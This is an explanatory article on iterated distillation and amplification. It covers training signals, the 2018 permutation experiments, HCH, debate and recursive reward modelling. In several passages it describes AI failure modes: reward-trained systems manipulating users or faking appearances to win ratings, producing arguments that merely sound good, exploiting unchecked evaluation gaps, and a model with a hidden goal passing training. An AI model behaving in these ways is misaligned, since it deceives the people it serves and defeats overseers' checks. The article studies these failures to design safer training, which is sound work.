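# Iterated Distillation and Amplification as a Black-Box Approach to AI Alignment

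## What problem is iterated distillation and amplification meant to solve?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), often called iterated amplification, is a method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that no human can perform or judge directly. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when the main paper on it came out, developed the idea between about 2014 and 2018. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current model, a new model learns to reproduce those answers, and the cycle repeats. IDA is an approach to AI alignment, the work of making an AI system of a given ability try to do what its operators want.

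Machine learning systems get better at whatever their developers can measure, but much of what people would most like help with is hard to measure.

### Where a training signal comes from

In ordinary programming, a person who wants a computer to play tic-tac-toe writes down the rule for every move, so they must know how to play well. Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* explains to beginners that machine learning replaces this with a search over possible programs. The search needs a way to tell better programs from worse ones.

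In supervised learning, the developer supplies many inputs paired with correct outputs, such as labelled photographs, and training adjusts the system until its outputs match. Imitation learning works the same way, using examples of an expert's behaviour for the system to copy. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The training distribution is the range of situations the system meets during training, and good results within that range do not guarantee good results outside it.

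All of these methods depend on a training signal, which measures how well the system is doing. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Dario Amodei point out that the formal theory of machine learning usually assumes this signal is available, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort training signals into three kinds. An algorithmic signal is one that a program can compute, such as the winner of a game of Go. A human signal comes from a person who either does the task as a demonstration or judges how well the system did it. Beyond these lie tasks that a person can neither do well nor judge from watching the system at work: economic policy, the advance of science, the security of a large computer network. A person may be able to judge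 some of them in the very long run, by looking at several years of economic growth for instance, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. They give one example for each kind of signal under each way of posing the learning problem:

| | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
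| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018, most machine learning was applied to tasks like image classification and game playing. Reinforcement learning from human judgement was fairly new. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked non-experts which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour was better, and used their choices to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. But the method needs someone who can tell which clip is better. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column.

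Their example is comparing two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate human planners' judgments, but those judgments may be far from the best ones. The developer could instead train the model to predict how transit systems perform over the long term, but each new data point would take ten years to collect.

A person can still judge pieces of the question, such as which design costs less, which serves more people, which groups of riders each design serves badly, and what could go wrong with it. Each piece splits into smaller ones. To compare construction costs, for example, one can find out what similar projects cost and work out how this project differs from them. Other pieces depend on values, such as how much risk to accept, or how to weigh costs now against costs in thirty years. Data can't settle those, so the person who combines the answers has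 to supply the values.

Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn these value judgements while it learns to do the task well. The more familiar plan is to write down a reward function first and then train a capable agent to maximise it. In their scheme, the goal is implicit in how the human combines the answers to smaller questions. They drew up the tree of transit questions by hand as an illustration and did not test it, so it remains open whether real planning problems can be divided so cleanly.

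### What goes wrong with a substitute measure

When developers can't get an accurate signal, they usually use a proxy, something they can measure quickly and that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well rise together for most products, but a reinforcement learning system is rewarded only for the ratings. It gets the same reward for keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings as it does for serving them well. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

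Hard optimisation makes the trouble worse. A transit plan's measured score is $P = V + E$, where $V$ is the plan's real worth and $E$ is the measurement error. If a city takes the best-scoring of ten plans by ordinary engineers, the errors will be fairly small, so it mostly chooses on $V$. A system that searches millions of plans, including strange ones, returns the plan with the highest $P$. If some of those plans have an enormous $E$, such as one that delights riders in the survey year by putting off all maintenance, the search will tend to find them.

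Christiano and colleagues cite small cases of this from a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution research and from an earlier account of faulty reward functions by Amodei and Jack Clark. They present their larger claim, that the same pathology could cause systemic crashes at large scale, as a forecast.

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer what people value from how they behave, which might remove the need for the proxy. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would work for tasks beyond human scale. The system would need a model of human thought good enough to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits. The researchers argue that behaviour alone can't identify the right model, because nobody observes the true preferences to check it against.

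### Imitation is safer, reward reaches further

Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, arranged these options along a spectrum in a summary of Christiano's scheme, using a personal assistant as her example. *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (habryka, 2018) linked to the summary on the forum LessWrong in March 2018.

Methods for training an AI assistant range from copying people closely to rewarding results. A model that does what a competent human assistant would do stays within the range of known human behaviour, which considerably reduces the risk of misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. However, the model will never plan or write better than the person it copies, though it may be quicker. If the developer instead rewards the model according to how satisfied the user is with the eventual results, it can find methods that no human assistant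 has thought of. But the developer then has to define satisfaction as an objective, and if the definition is even slightly wrong, the behaviour that best meets it can still be disastrous.

The same tradeoff appears inside reinforcement learning. A developer can reward final outcomes, or can reward each step according to how reasonable it looks to the overseer, the person who supervises the training. Step-by-step reward is more cautious, but it can amount to rewarding the final outcome. For example, the overseer might assign a value $V(s)$ to each state $s$ and reward each step by the rise in value, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Over $T$ steps the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to $V(s_T) - V(s_0)$. The model then maximises the overseer's opinion of the final outcome, which is what the developer wanted to avoid. A short horizon keeps the method narrow, because a few steps leave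 less room to reach a state that looks good to the overseer but isn't.

If people can only align systems that replicate human behaviour, Cotra asks, how could they build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the broad competence of a human mind) that is both aligned and far more capable than the best humans? IDA's proposed answer is still to copy a person, but one whom AI assistants have made more capable.

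### Why the aligned system has to keep up

A cautious developer could stop at the safe end and use only human-level imitation, but Christiano thinks this would not last. His slides from January 2017 give the aim as aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work" (Christiano, 2017). If the aligned version does less or costs more, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. Preventing this becomes a legal and political problem, because everyone has to agree to use the weaker systems and each party gains by breaking the agreement. The further the aligned version falls short, the harder that problem is.

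This is why he asks that an aligned system be competitive, meaning nearly as capable and as cheap as the best unaligned alternative. (Avoiding an unsafe AI is easy in itself, he remarks: one can build a spreadsheet.) He has also stated a stricter version, in which the share of resources that goes to alignment should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. For an early design of the scheme he wrote out the extra cost roughly as follows:

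overhead = slowdown of training + (overseer calls per model call) × (cost of an overseer call relative to a model call)

The slowdown comes from learning a reward function and from making the model reliable in unfamiliar situations. With a slowdown of 10%, one call to the overseer for every 10,000 calls to the model, and an overseer 1,000 times as expensive as the model, the overhead is 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. Christiano said he would be happy with numbers like these, which were not based on measurements.

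The demand for competitiveness may well be stricter than safety needs. Christiano himself expects society to accept some loss of competitiveness for the sake of alignment, and researchers who hold out for almost no loss could spend years looking for a solution that doesn't exist, when a somewhat less competitive method would have been enough. He defends the strict standard partly as a guard against self-deception. One can usually see that a method isn't competitive, but it is very hard to say how far short it falls, and a looser standard makes it easy to decide that things will probably be fine.

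Aligning whatever works also requires a guess about what will work. Christiano guesses that known methods may be enough. He uses the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour but was built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, which is modest but large enough to be worth preparing for. A line of code on his 2017 slides imports reinforcement learning from a module named "capabilities", illustrating his view that other people supply the learning power and the alignment researcher has to produce the reward function.

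In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano judges the value of alignment work by what fraction of the expected future people lose by getting alignment wrong and how far effort can change that fraction. Known methods look like a good target for this work because researchers can already describe roughly what the training would look like and needn't wait for a discovery. Even if AGI needs new ideas, it will probably use many of today's techniques. And if AGI comes soon, when early alignment work would matter most, it is more likely to be prosaic, meaning built with known methods.

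Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, think that aligning a prosaic AGI is probably infeasible and that people must first understand intelligence far more deeply. Christiano replies that proving this impossible would require ruling out every method anyone might find, and that he has seen no argument that strong. He adds that if the pessimists are right, it is important to know early, because coordination between developers would then be the only protection left. His reply is a good reason to try to align prosaic AGI, but it doesn't show that the attempt is likely to succeed.

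### From approval-directed agents to iterated amplification

The proposal changed its name several times. In December 2014 Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano hoped that a mistake in setting up such an agent would make it sluggish rather than turn it against its user, as a mistake in specifying a goal could. The drawback is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both itself and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how well it can act. He proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both in parallel, which is already close to IDA.

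In the same essay he doubted that a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and tests only their behaviour could produce approval-directed agents. He later added a note withdrawing this doubt. He now thought that either such a search or gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, could probably produce them, and he made work on that setting his main priority.

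The next version was called ALBA. Christiano's January 2017 slides introduce it under the heading of bootstrapping reward functions for reinforcement learning. That March he restated the idea more generally, with ALBA as one implementation. He put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%", but called the scheme extremely incomplete.

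The name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" comes from Cotra's summary. In a critique written on 16 March and published in May, MIRI (2018) treats "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" as descriptions of one approach. In October, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published their paper under the shorter name Iterated Amplification, with first experiments on toy problems. In the post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei said the idea was in its very early stages. A week after that post, Christiano (2018) began collecting his older essays in the series *Iterated Amplification*. He placed the essay on approval-directed agents under basic intuitions, and noted that these intuitions, though much less formal, may matter more than the scheme itself.

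## How does the training loop work, step by step?

At its shortest, iterated amplification is a loop of three lines. Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives it as pseudocode, with H for the human overseer and A for the model:

```
A ← random initialisation
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

`Amplify` stands for the human working with copies of the current model, and `Distill` for training the next model on the results. Cotra calls the scheme a template because researchers still have to fill in both steps. The first line starts with a random model, which confused some readers because such a model can't help anybody. The human can ignore these useless assistants and do the task alone, so the first pass just trains the model on the unaided human's work. Over later passes, the assistants get better while the human stays the same.

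Cotra's example assumes that imitation gives the first model nearly human ability as a personal assistant, so the human can give one copy the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the client's budget. One commenter, citing a discussion with Christiano, calls this account of the first stage misleading. By contrast, the 2018 experiments started from random models.

### One question, one transcript

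For those experiments Christiano and colleagues filled in both steps. Their model, X, answers questions. The overseer amplifies it by delegating, and X learns from the results by supervised learning. They write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the composite system of H and several copies of X working on one question, which runs as follows:

1. H receives a question $Q$.
2. H writes a subquestion $Q_1$ whose answer would help, and X returns a subanswer $A_1$.
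3. H reads $A_1$, writes $Q_2$, and carries on until there are $k$ subanswers, where $k$ is a fixed number.
4. H writes the final answer $A$.

The training program stores all of this as a transcript, $\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.

The decomposition is only one level deep. X has to answer $Q_1$ without helpers, and can do so only if it has already learned to answer questions of that kind. The copies of X don't need to run in parallel. H can read one subanswer before choosing the next subquestion, which suits tasks that are hard to divide into parallel parts. Using many copies doesn't have to be efficient either. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from their answers.

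Many questions come with too much material for a person to read each time, such as a hundred-page design document. H therefore sees the question and only the small parts of the material they request, while X takes in all of it. In the experiments, H requests these parts by asking "primitive questions", each of which immediately returns one correct fact without going through X. X encodes the material once and reuses the encoding for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

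### The stand-in for the human

A neural network may need millions of examples, far more than a person can write. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to play the overseer's part. Given a transcript so far, H′ predicts the next subquestion or the final answer. It has to learn only how H splits questions and combines answers, and not how to solve the whole task, so it can manage with much less data. (For the permutation task described below, about 7,000 calls to the overseer were enough.)

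Training then consists of four processes that run in parallel, with questions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

```
start with X and H′ untrained
run all four at once, until training ends:
    1. draw Q from D; answer it with Amplify^H(X);
       store the transcript (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A)
    2. train H′ to predict H's subquestions and final answers
       in the stored transcripts
    3. draw Q from D; answer it with Amplify^H′(X);
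       store the pair (Q, A)
    4. train X to predict A from Q on the stored pairs
```

The overseer, H, takes part only in process 1. Process 3 produces the training data for X without H. In the experiments, a hard-coded algorithm replaced H even in process 1. Human mistakes in splitting questions therefore couldn't affect the results, but the experiments also didn't test whether people can do H's job.

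Both models learn from targets that keep changing. As X improves, H receives better subanswers and responds to them differently, so H′ has to keep learning from fresh transcripts. X imitates $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, which improves whenever X does. To keep training stable, process 3 uses an average of X over roughly the last 1,000 training batches instead of the newest version. Each answer takes between three and ten calls to both X and H′, which roughly doubles the computation per question compared with training on ready-made answers.

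Another way to save human time, besides using a separate predictor, is to let the model itself stand in for the human. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, suggests doing this in a fixed fraction of cases, or more often when the model is confident.

### A worked example: powers of a permutation

A permutation $\sigma$ of $N$ items sends each item to an item, with no two going to the same place. Applying it $k$ times to an item $x$ gives $\sigma^k(x)$. In one of the five tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, X has to compute $\sigma^k(x)$ for $k$ from 2 to 63. The only primitive question is "What is $\sigma(x)$?", and the overseer follows two rules:

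$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

Suppose there are eight items in a ring, numbered 1 to 8, and $\sigma$ moves each one to the next, with 8 going back to 1. The overseer has to find $\sigma^{13}(1)$. Since $13 = 2 \times 6 + 1$, the second rule gives

$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(x))).$$

H asks X for $\sigma^6(1)$ and gets 7, then asks for $\sigma^6(7)$ and gets 5. H looks up $\sigma(5)$, which is 6, and gives that as the final answer. X now has a training example that pairs the question "What is $\sigma^{13}(1)$?" with the answer 6.

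This works only if X already knows sixth powers, and an untrained X would return nonsense. Sixth powers depend on third powers, since $\sigma^6(x) = \sigma^3(\sigma^3(x))$, and H can find third powers with three lookups. The chain runs from 13 to 6 to 3 to 1. It is easiest to follow in idealised rounds, in which X masters everything the amplified system can do before the next round begins:

| Round | What H relies on | Powers X learns |
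|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookups of $\sigma$ alone | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | X's answers for powers 2 to 3 | 4 to 7 |
| 3 | X's answers for powers 4 to 7 | 8 to 15 |
| 4 | X's answers for powers 8 to 15 | 16 to 31 |
| 5 | X's answers for powers 16 to 31 | 32 to 63 |

X can answer $\sigma^{13}$ after round three. In general, after round $n$ it can answer every power of $\sigma$ with an exponent below $2^{n+1}$, so each round doubles the range of exponents.

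Real training is continuous and has no rounds. Christiano and colleagues plot accuracy separately for each band of powers. In every band, X is less accurate than the amplified system it imitates. The amplified system is slightly less accurate on a given band than X is on the band below, because it needs several correct answers from X to produce one correct answer.

The example also shows why the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ matters. If the training questions were all about thirteenth powers, X would never learn the sixth powers that H needs to ask about. Halving an exponent and rounding down drops its last binary digit, so 13 (1101) leads to 6 (110), then 3 (11), then 1. Christiano and colleagues choose the number of binary digits in $k$ first and then fill in the digits at random, so each of the five possible lengths gets about a fifth of the questions. If they had drawn $k$ evenly from 2 to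 63, only 2 of the 62 possible powers, about 3%, would have been the squares and cubes that all the higher powers depend on. Choosing $\mathcal{D}$ is harder with real questions, because the designer has to work out which subquestions will come up and include them.

As an ordinary recursive program, the halving rule would be no better than following the ring, since it still takes thirteen lookups to apply $\sigma$ thirteen times. Here it generates training examples for X. The trained X answers in one call and may use a method unrelated to halving.

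### HCH, the tree behind the answer

X answers in one call, but its answer stands in for seven consultations with overseers. One overseer splits the thirteenth power, two more would split the two sixth powers, and four would work out the third powers from lookups.

Christiano calls the idealised version of this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans consulting HCH*, he describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. This gives useful answers only if each Hugh passes on simpler questions than the one he received. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody works on it. If the questions form a loop, more than one set of answers can fit the definition, and some of those may be bad.

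Beth Barnes, who worked on related methods at OpenAI, explained the tree on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP using the question of where to go on holiday. One copy of you looks up flight prices, another compares the climates of different places, and another checks travel restrictions. You then combine what they found. IDA replaces the copies with a model that imitates you on these small tasks. The next model imitates you working with the first model, so it imitates a tree two levels deep, and each repetition adds a level.

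The number of people in such a tree grows quickly. Let each person ask $b$ subquestions, with $b > 1$, and let $T(n)$ be the number of human consultations in a tree with $n$ levels, one for each idealised round. At the bottom a person answers alone, so $T(1) = 1$. Each further level adds one person on top of $b$ smaller trees, so $T(n) = 1 + b\,T(n-1)$. Adding up the levels gives

$$T(n) = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{n-1} = \frac{b^n - 1}{b - 1}.$$

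The permutation example has $b = 2$ and $n = 3$, which gives 7 consultations. With ten subquestions per question and five rounds, the tree contains 11,111 consultations. If each took an hour, a single answer would need more than five years of full-time work.

Nobody has to carry out all those consultations. Making one training example in round five takes one consultation with the overseer (or with H′) and ten calls to the model from round four. The distilled model then answers in one call. The main attraction of the loop is that making an example takes the same amount of work in every round, while the tree it represents becomes about $b$ times larger each time.

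Hubinger describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, where a model imitates its own amplified version perfectly and has nothing left to learn. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time, so a real X can only approximate the HCH tree.

### Copying the answer or earning a score

So far, X has learned by copying. For each stored pair $(Q, A)$, training raises the probability that X assigns to $A$, which is the same as minimising $-\log p_X(A \mid Q)$. Christiano and colleagues used this form of distillation in all their experiments, but they suspected that many important applications would instead use the amplified system to provide rewards. X would propose an answer $A$, the overseer would judge it with the help of copies of X, and reinforcement learning would train X to maximise the expected score $r(Q, A)$.

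Suppose the task is to write a report on a company's finances. Under imitation, H splits the report into parts, has copies of X draft them, and combines the drafts. X then learns to write what this team wrote. Under reward, X writes the whole report. H has copies of X check the figures, look for omissions, and compare the conclusions with the evidence, then grades the report.

Hubinger calls these two versions imitative amplification and approval-based amplification. Approval has an advantage wherever judging an answer is easier than producing one. A person can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had, so a model trained on approval could bring in arguments that no human in an HCH tree would produce. It could also learn to produce arguments that merely sound good. People will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but the model may look better than it is if its bad ideas take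 years to fail.

The choice between imitation and approval also changes what the loop converges to. Imitation converges to HCH, a tree made up entirely of humans. Approval converges to a tree in which humans alternate with models, each trained to maximise the approval of a human assisted by an earlier model. Hubinger finds this tree much harder to analyse, because one has to predict the behaviour of an arbitrary approval-maximising model at every level. But if the human scores each answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it, maximising approval amounts to imitation, and the limit is HCH again.

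A developer can also mix the two. Hubinger describes a version that trains the model both to imitate its amplified self and to help the human do well at a separately rewarded task. If the developer gradually reduces the weight on the reward, the limit is again HCH. In all these versions, what X learns depends on what the overseer would say or approve of, which is unusual compared with game-playing programs.

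### The same loop in board games

Two research teams used nearly the same loop for board games in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call theirs expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow tree search, the expert, which looks ahead through many possible continuations of the game. The improved apprentice then guides the next search. Anthony and colleagues measured both steps in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. Distillation lost very little playing strength, since the network without any search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Amplification gained a great deal. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the unguided search, while doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

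AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has the same structure. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train a network with parameters $\theta$ that outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a predicted result $v$. A tree search uses both to arrive at better move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Training then minimises

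$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is distillation, since it pulls the network's moves towards those of the search. The last term only keeps the parameters small. The first term, which compares the predicted result with the actual result $z$, has no counterpart in iterated amplification. The rules of the game fix $z$ at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win.

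Expert iteration and AlphaZero both have an objective from outside the loop, but iterated amplification doesn't. Even two players making random moves will finish a game, so AlphaZero receives true results from the start. X can learn only from the overseer's work. Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* still treats AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a proof of concept for the scheme. In his view, the important similarity is that both repeat some method of improving a policy until the policy stops changing. If people can find a method that makes a policy smarter while preserving its alignment, the same algorithm should produce powerful and aligned systems. In the discussion below the essay, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gave this as one reason for running experiments on iterated amplification.

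The analogy to Go also can't show that the loop preserves anyone's values. Alex Mennen (2018) points out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating its alignment from its capability. Success in Go therefore shows only that the loop can build skill.

### Debate

Debate uses a similar tree of questions but follows only one path through it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies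 that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows only the passport question, so the judge doesn't hear about other considerations, such as the beaches, that neither side needed to raise.

The ring of eight items shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose a debater claims that $\sigma^{13}(1)$ is 5, when it is 6. The debater has to support this with claims about two sixth powers and one lookup, at least one of which must be false. The opponent picks a false one, such as the claim that $\sigma^6(7)$ is 4. The debater then has to defend that with two claims about third powers, and the opponent again picks a false one. At the last step, the judge looks up a single value of $\sigma$ and sees that the claim is false. Irving and colleagues give a similar protocol for counting the primes up to a large number, in which the debaters keep halving the disputed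 range until the judge has one number to check. In a tree with five levels and ten branches at each split, the judge examines the five questions on one path instead of all 11,111.

Irving and colleagues say this works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they regard as an empirical question. To illustrate how far debate could reach in theory, they use the analogy of a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal debaters, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But optimal debaters might need enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving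 and Piliouras, 2023) studies protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues this line of theory.

In iterated amplification, each subquestion goes to an independent copy of X that isn't trained to favor any answer to the main question, whereas debate relies on a debater trained to defend a position and an opponent whose challenges discourage false answers. Both methods depend on much the same assumption, that people can answer hard questions by way of easier ones, and Christiano and Irving have expected them to succeed or fail together. After training, neither method needs its full procedure, because a distilled X or a trained debater can state its answer directly.

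### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by a DeepMind team in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), applies the loop to evaluating an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. In the recursive version, the user trains a series of agents, starting with $A_1$, which the user trains without help. At each later step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate agent $A_k$. If $A_k$ is learning to write a fantasy novel, for example, assistants can summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user can then give feedback without reading every draft from beginning to end. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel,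 so the user can train the assistants first.

The DeepMind team describes this as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling as the distillation step. Hubinger shows that the two diagrams match if all the agents are the same model at different stages of training. The user with an assistant is then the amplified system, and the next agent is the distilled one. But here the assistants help evaluate the work, whereas in the question-answering version of IDA they help produce the answer. A reward model can also score a long course of action, not just a single answer, so the agent may learn long-term strategies that imitation or step-by-step approval wouldn't teach.

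Omissions also matter more when splitting up an evaluation than when splitting up a question. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, subanswers only have to help a little. The DeepMind team warns that in recursive reward modelling the list of things to check has to be complete, because the new agent may change any unchecked aspect in arbitrary ways. If the assistants check the novel's plot, grammar and characters but not whether its chapters were copied from someone else's book, an agent that copies chapters can still get a high score. The team suggests having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the proposal leaves out.

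## What does the scheme treat as a black box?

A black box is a component that people use only through its inputs and outputs, with no claim about how it works inside. Iterated amplification treats the learning algorithm, the trained model, and the human overseer's thinking as black boxes. Christiano makes a different assumption about each, and any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

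Christiano was working this way before he had the scheme. In *The Steering Problem*, which abridges a document from 2014, he asks what people could do if somebody else had already built human-level mental abilities. He models each ability as a black box with a contract, using Hugh, the man from HCH, as the standard. A question-answering box is "Hugh-level" if its probabilities are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A learning box is Hugh-level if, after any series of labelled examples, its guess at the next label is on average at least as good as his. The problem is to write a program that uses these boxes and is as useful as a Hugh who wants to help.

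Christiano says it isn't clear how to solve the problem even with a more powerful box, such as one that runs any algorithm in a single step. For example, unlimited computation could find the plan for an academic conference that scores highest on any given measure, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a conference good.

The steering problem starts from abilities that already exist, whereas iterated amplification has to train them. The contract therefore moves to the learning algorithm.

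### The learning algorithm

The learner receives question-answer pairs produced by the amplified system. It has to return a new model, $X'$, that predicts those answers well on questions from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log p_{X'}(A \mid Q)\right]$$

is small. That is the whole interface. Christiano and colleagues used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but any other learner that met the contract would do. Christiano wrote in March 2017 that the basic strategy also applies to techniques like evolution, which people had traditionally regarded as very bad news for controlling AI.

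The rest of the scheme needs only the learner's inputs and outputs, so someone can write the program before a suitable learner exists. Christiano did this in *alba*, the code for the earlier version of the scheme, and ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities. He wanted to make the proposal precise, and described the system as theoretical, with several deal-breaking problems.

The contract covers only questions from $\mathcal{D}$, so it does not specify what the model does with unfamiliar kinds of questions. A model with a hidden goal could also satisfy it perfectly. Christiano treats such failures as a separate problem of making machine learning reliable, since a model trained on a perfectly correct reward could fail in the same way. Separating out this problem makes the scheme easier to think about, but a developer who wants a safe system still needs both the scheme and reliable machine learning.

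A new model can acquire an ability only if the amplified system has it and the learner is also good enough to pick it up. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had to train on small versions of each task and work up to larger ones. Supervised learning needed the same curriculum, even with the true answers. So developers have to know what their learner can learn easily, though they needn't know how it represents what it has learned.

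### The trained model

Christiano and colleagues split problems into parts only to make training data for X. They expect that the procedure X learns will generally not mirror the one that produced this data, and that X may use rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. Neural networks with a recursive design, by contrast, split a problem into parts and solve the parts each time they run.

The ring of eight items shows how much the two procedures can differ. The overseer finds $\sigma^{13}(1)$ from two sixth powers and a lookup. A trained X could instead use a shortcut that isn't in the overseer's rules. Eight steps lead back to the start, so thirteen steps end at the same item as five. Five steps from 1 lead to 6, which is also the overseer's answer. The shortcut also gives $\sigma^{61}(1) = 6$ directly, since $61 = 7 \times 8 + 5$.

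Christiano and colleagues want X to have this freedom. People can often divide an interesting problem into easier parts, but solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than looking at the whole. If X had to work through the tree to answer each question, it would lose most of the benefit of distillation.

The drawback is that the stored transcripts show how the amplified system reached an answer, not how X does. An overseer may have approved every step in the tree, but that approval applies to X only to the extent that X gives the same answers. When X's answer differs from the amplified system's, nobody has a readable record of how X reached its answer.

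### The human's reasoning

The scheme relies on one assumption about people, stated in OpenAI's announcement: given a piece of a task, a human can identify clear smaller components that make it up. How the human does this doesn't matter, because X and H′ learn from what the human writes.

Inverse reinforcement learning cannot treat the human as a black box, because it needs an account of how people make mistakes before it can infer what they want. Suppose a chess player gives away her queen. If she always plays well, she must have wanted to lose it, but if she sometimes blunders, she may have wanted to keep it.

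In Christiano's less demanding alternative, the AI learns to optimise for people's short-term approval of each action, as Alex Zhu explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018). Zhu argues that the fine detail of human values is hard to learn, but that it's much easier to learn which actions people would strongly object to.

Treating the human as a black box also means copying or satisfying a person who may be wrong. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano concedes that an AI built this way might "know" that people are making a mistake and still not care. A white-box approach would separate the person's motives from the rest of their psychology, producing something simpler than the whole person. But he couldn't see how to do this even in principle. Even with a perfectly accurate model of someone and unlimited time to think, he didn't know what kind of algorithm could classify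 a particular remark as an error.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, raised a related worry in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017). She argued that analysing amplification formally requires modelling humans as agents with limited computing power. She knew of no model of agents under which something like HCH would work, and thought that even with such a model it would be hard to show that real humans fit it. Christiano replied that abstractions such as optimisation power might be enough, without a detailed theory of limited reasoners. He didn't expect a formal proof for amplification, but hoped for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions supported by very good evidence.

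A commenter on Taylor's post asked what evidence could be good enough. With a white-box understanding of deliberation, people could define ideal reasoning and explain why a given algorithm approximates it. If they had only a black-box understanding, they would define ideal reasoning as whatever a group of humans would conclude in a safe and supportive environment, and then show that the practical system reaches similar conclusions. The commenter doubted that anyone could show this, because nobody can collect the final results of ideal philosophical reasoning for comparison, and a system that closely matched them on many questions could still differ on others.

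Christiano answered that an aligned AI has to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. It doesn't have to reach the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. He compared this to using a toaster. If he watches an ordinary engineer build one and sees that it toasts bread, he can reasonably use it without a philosophical theory of how engineers think.

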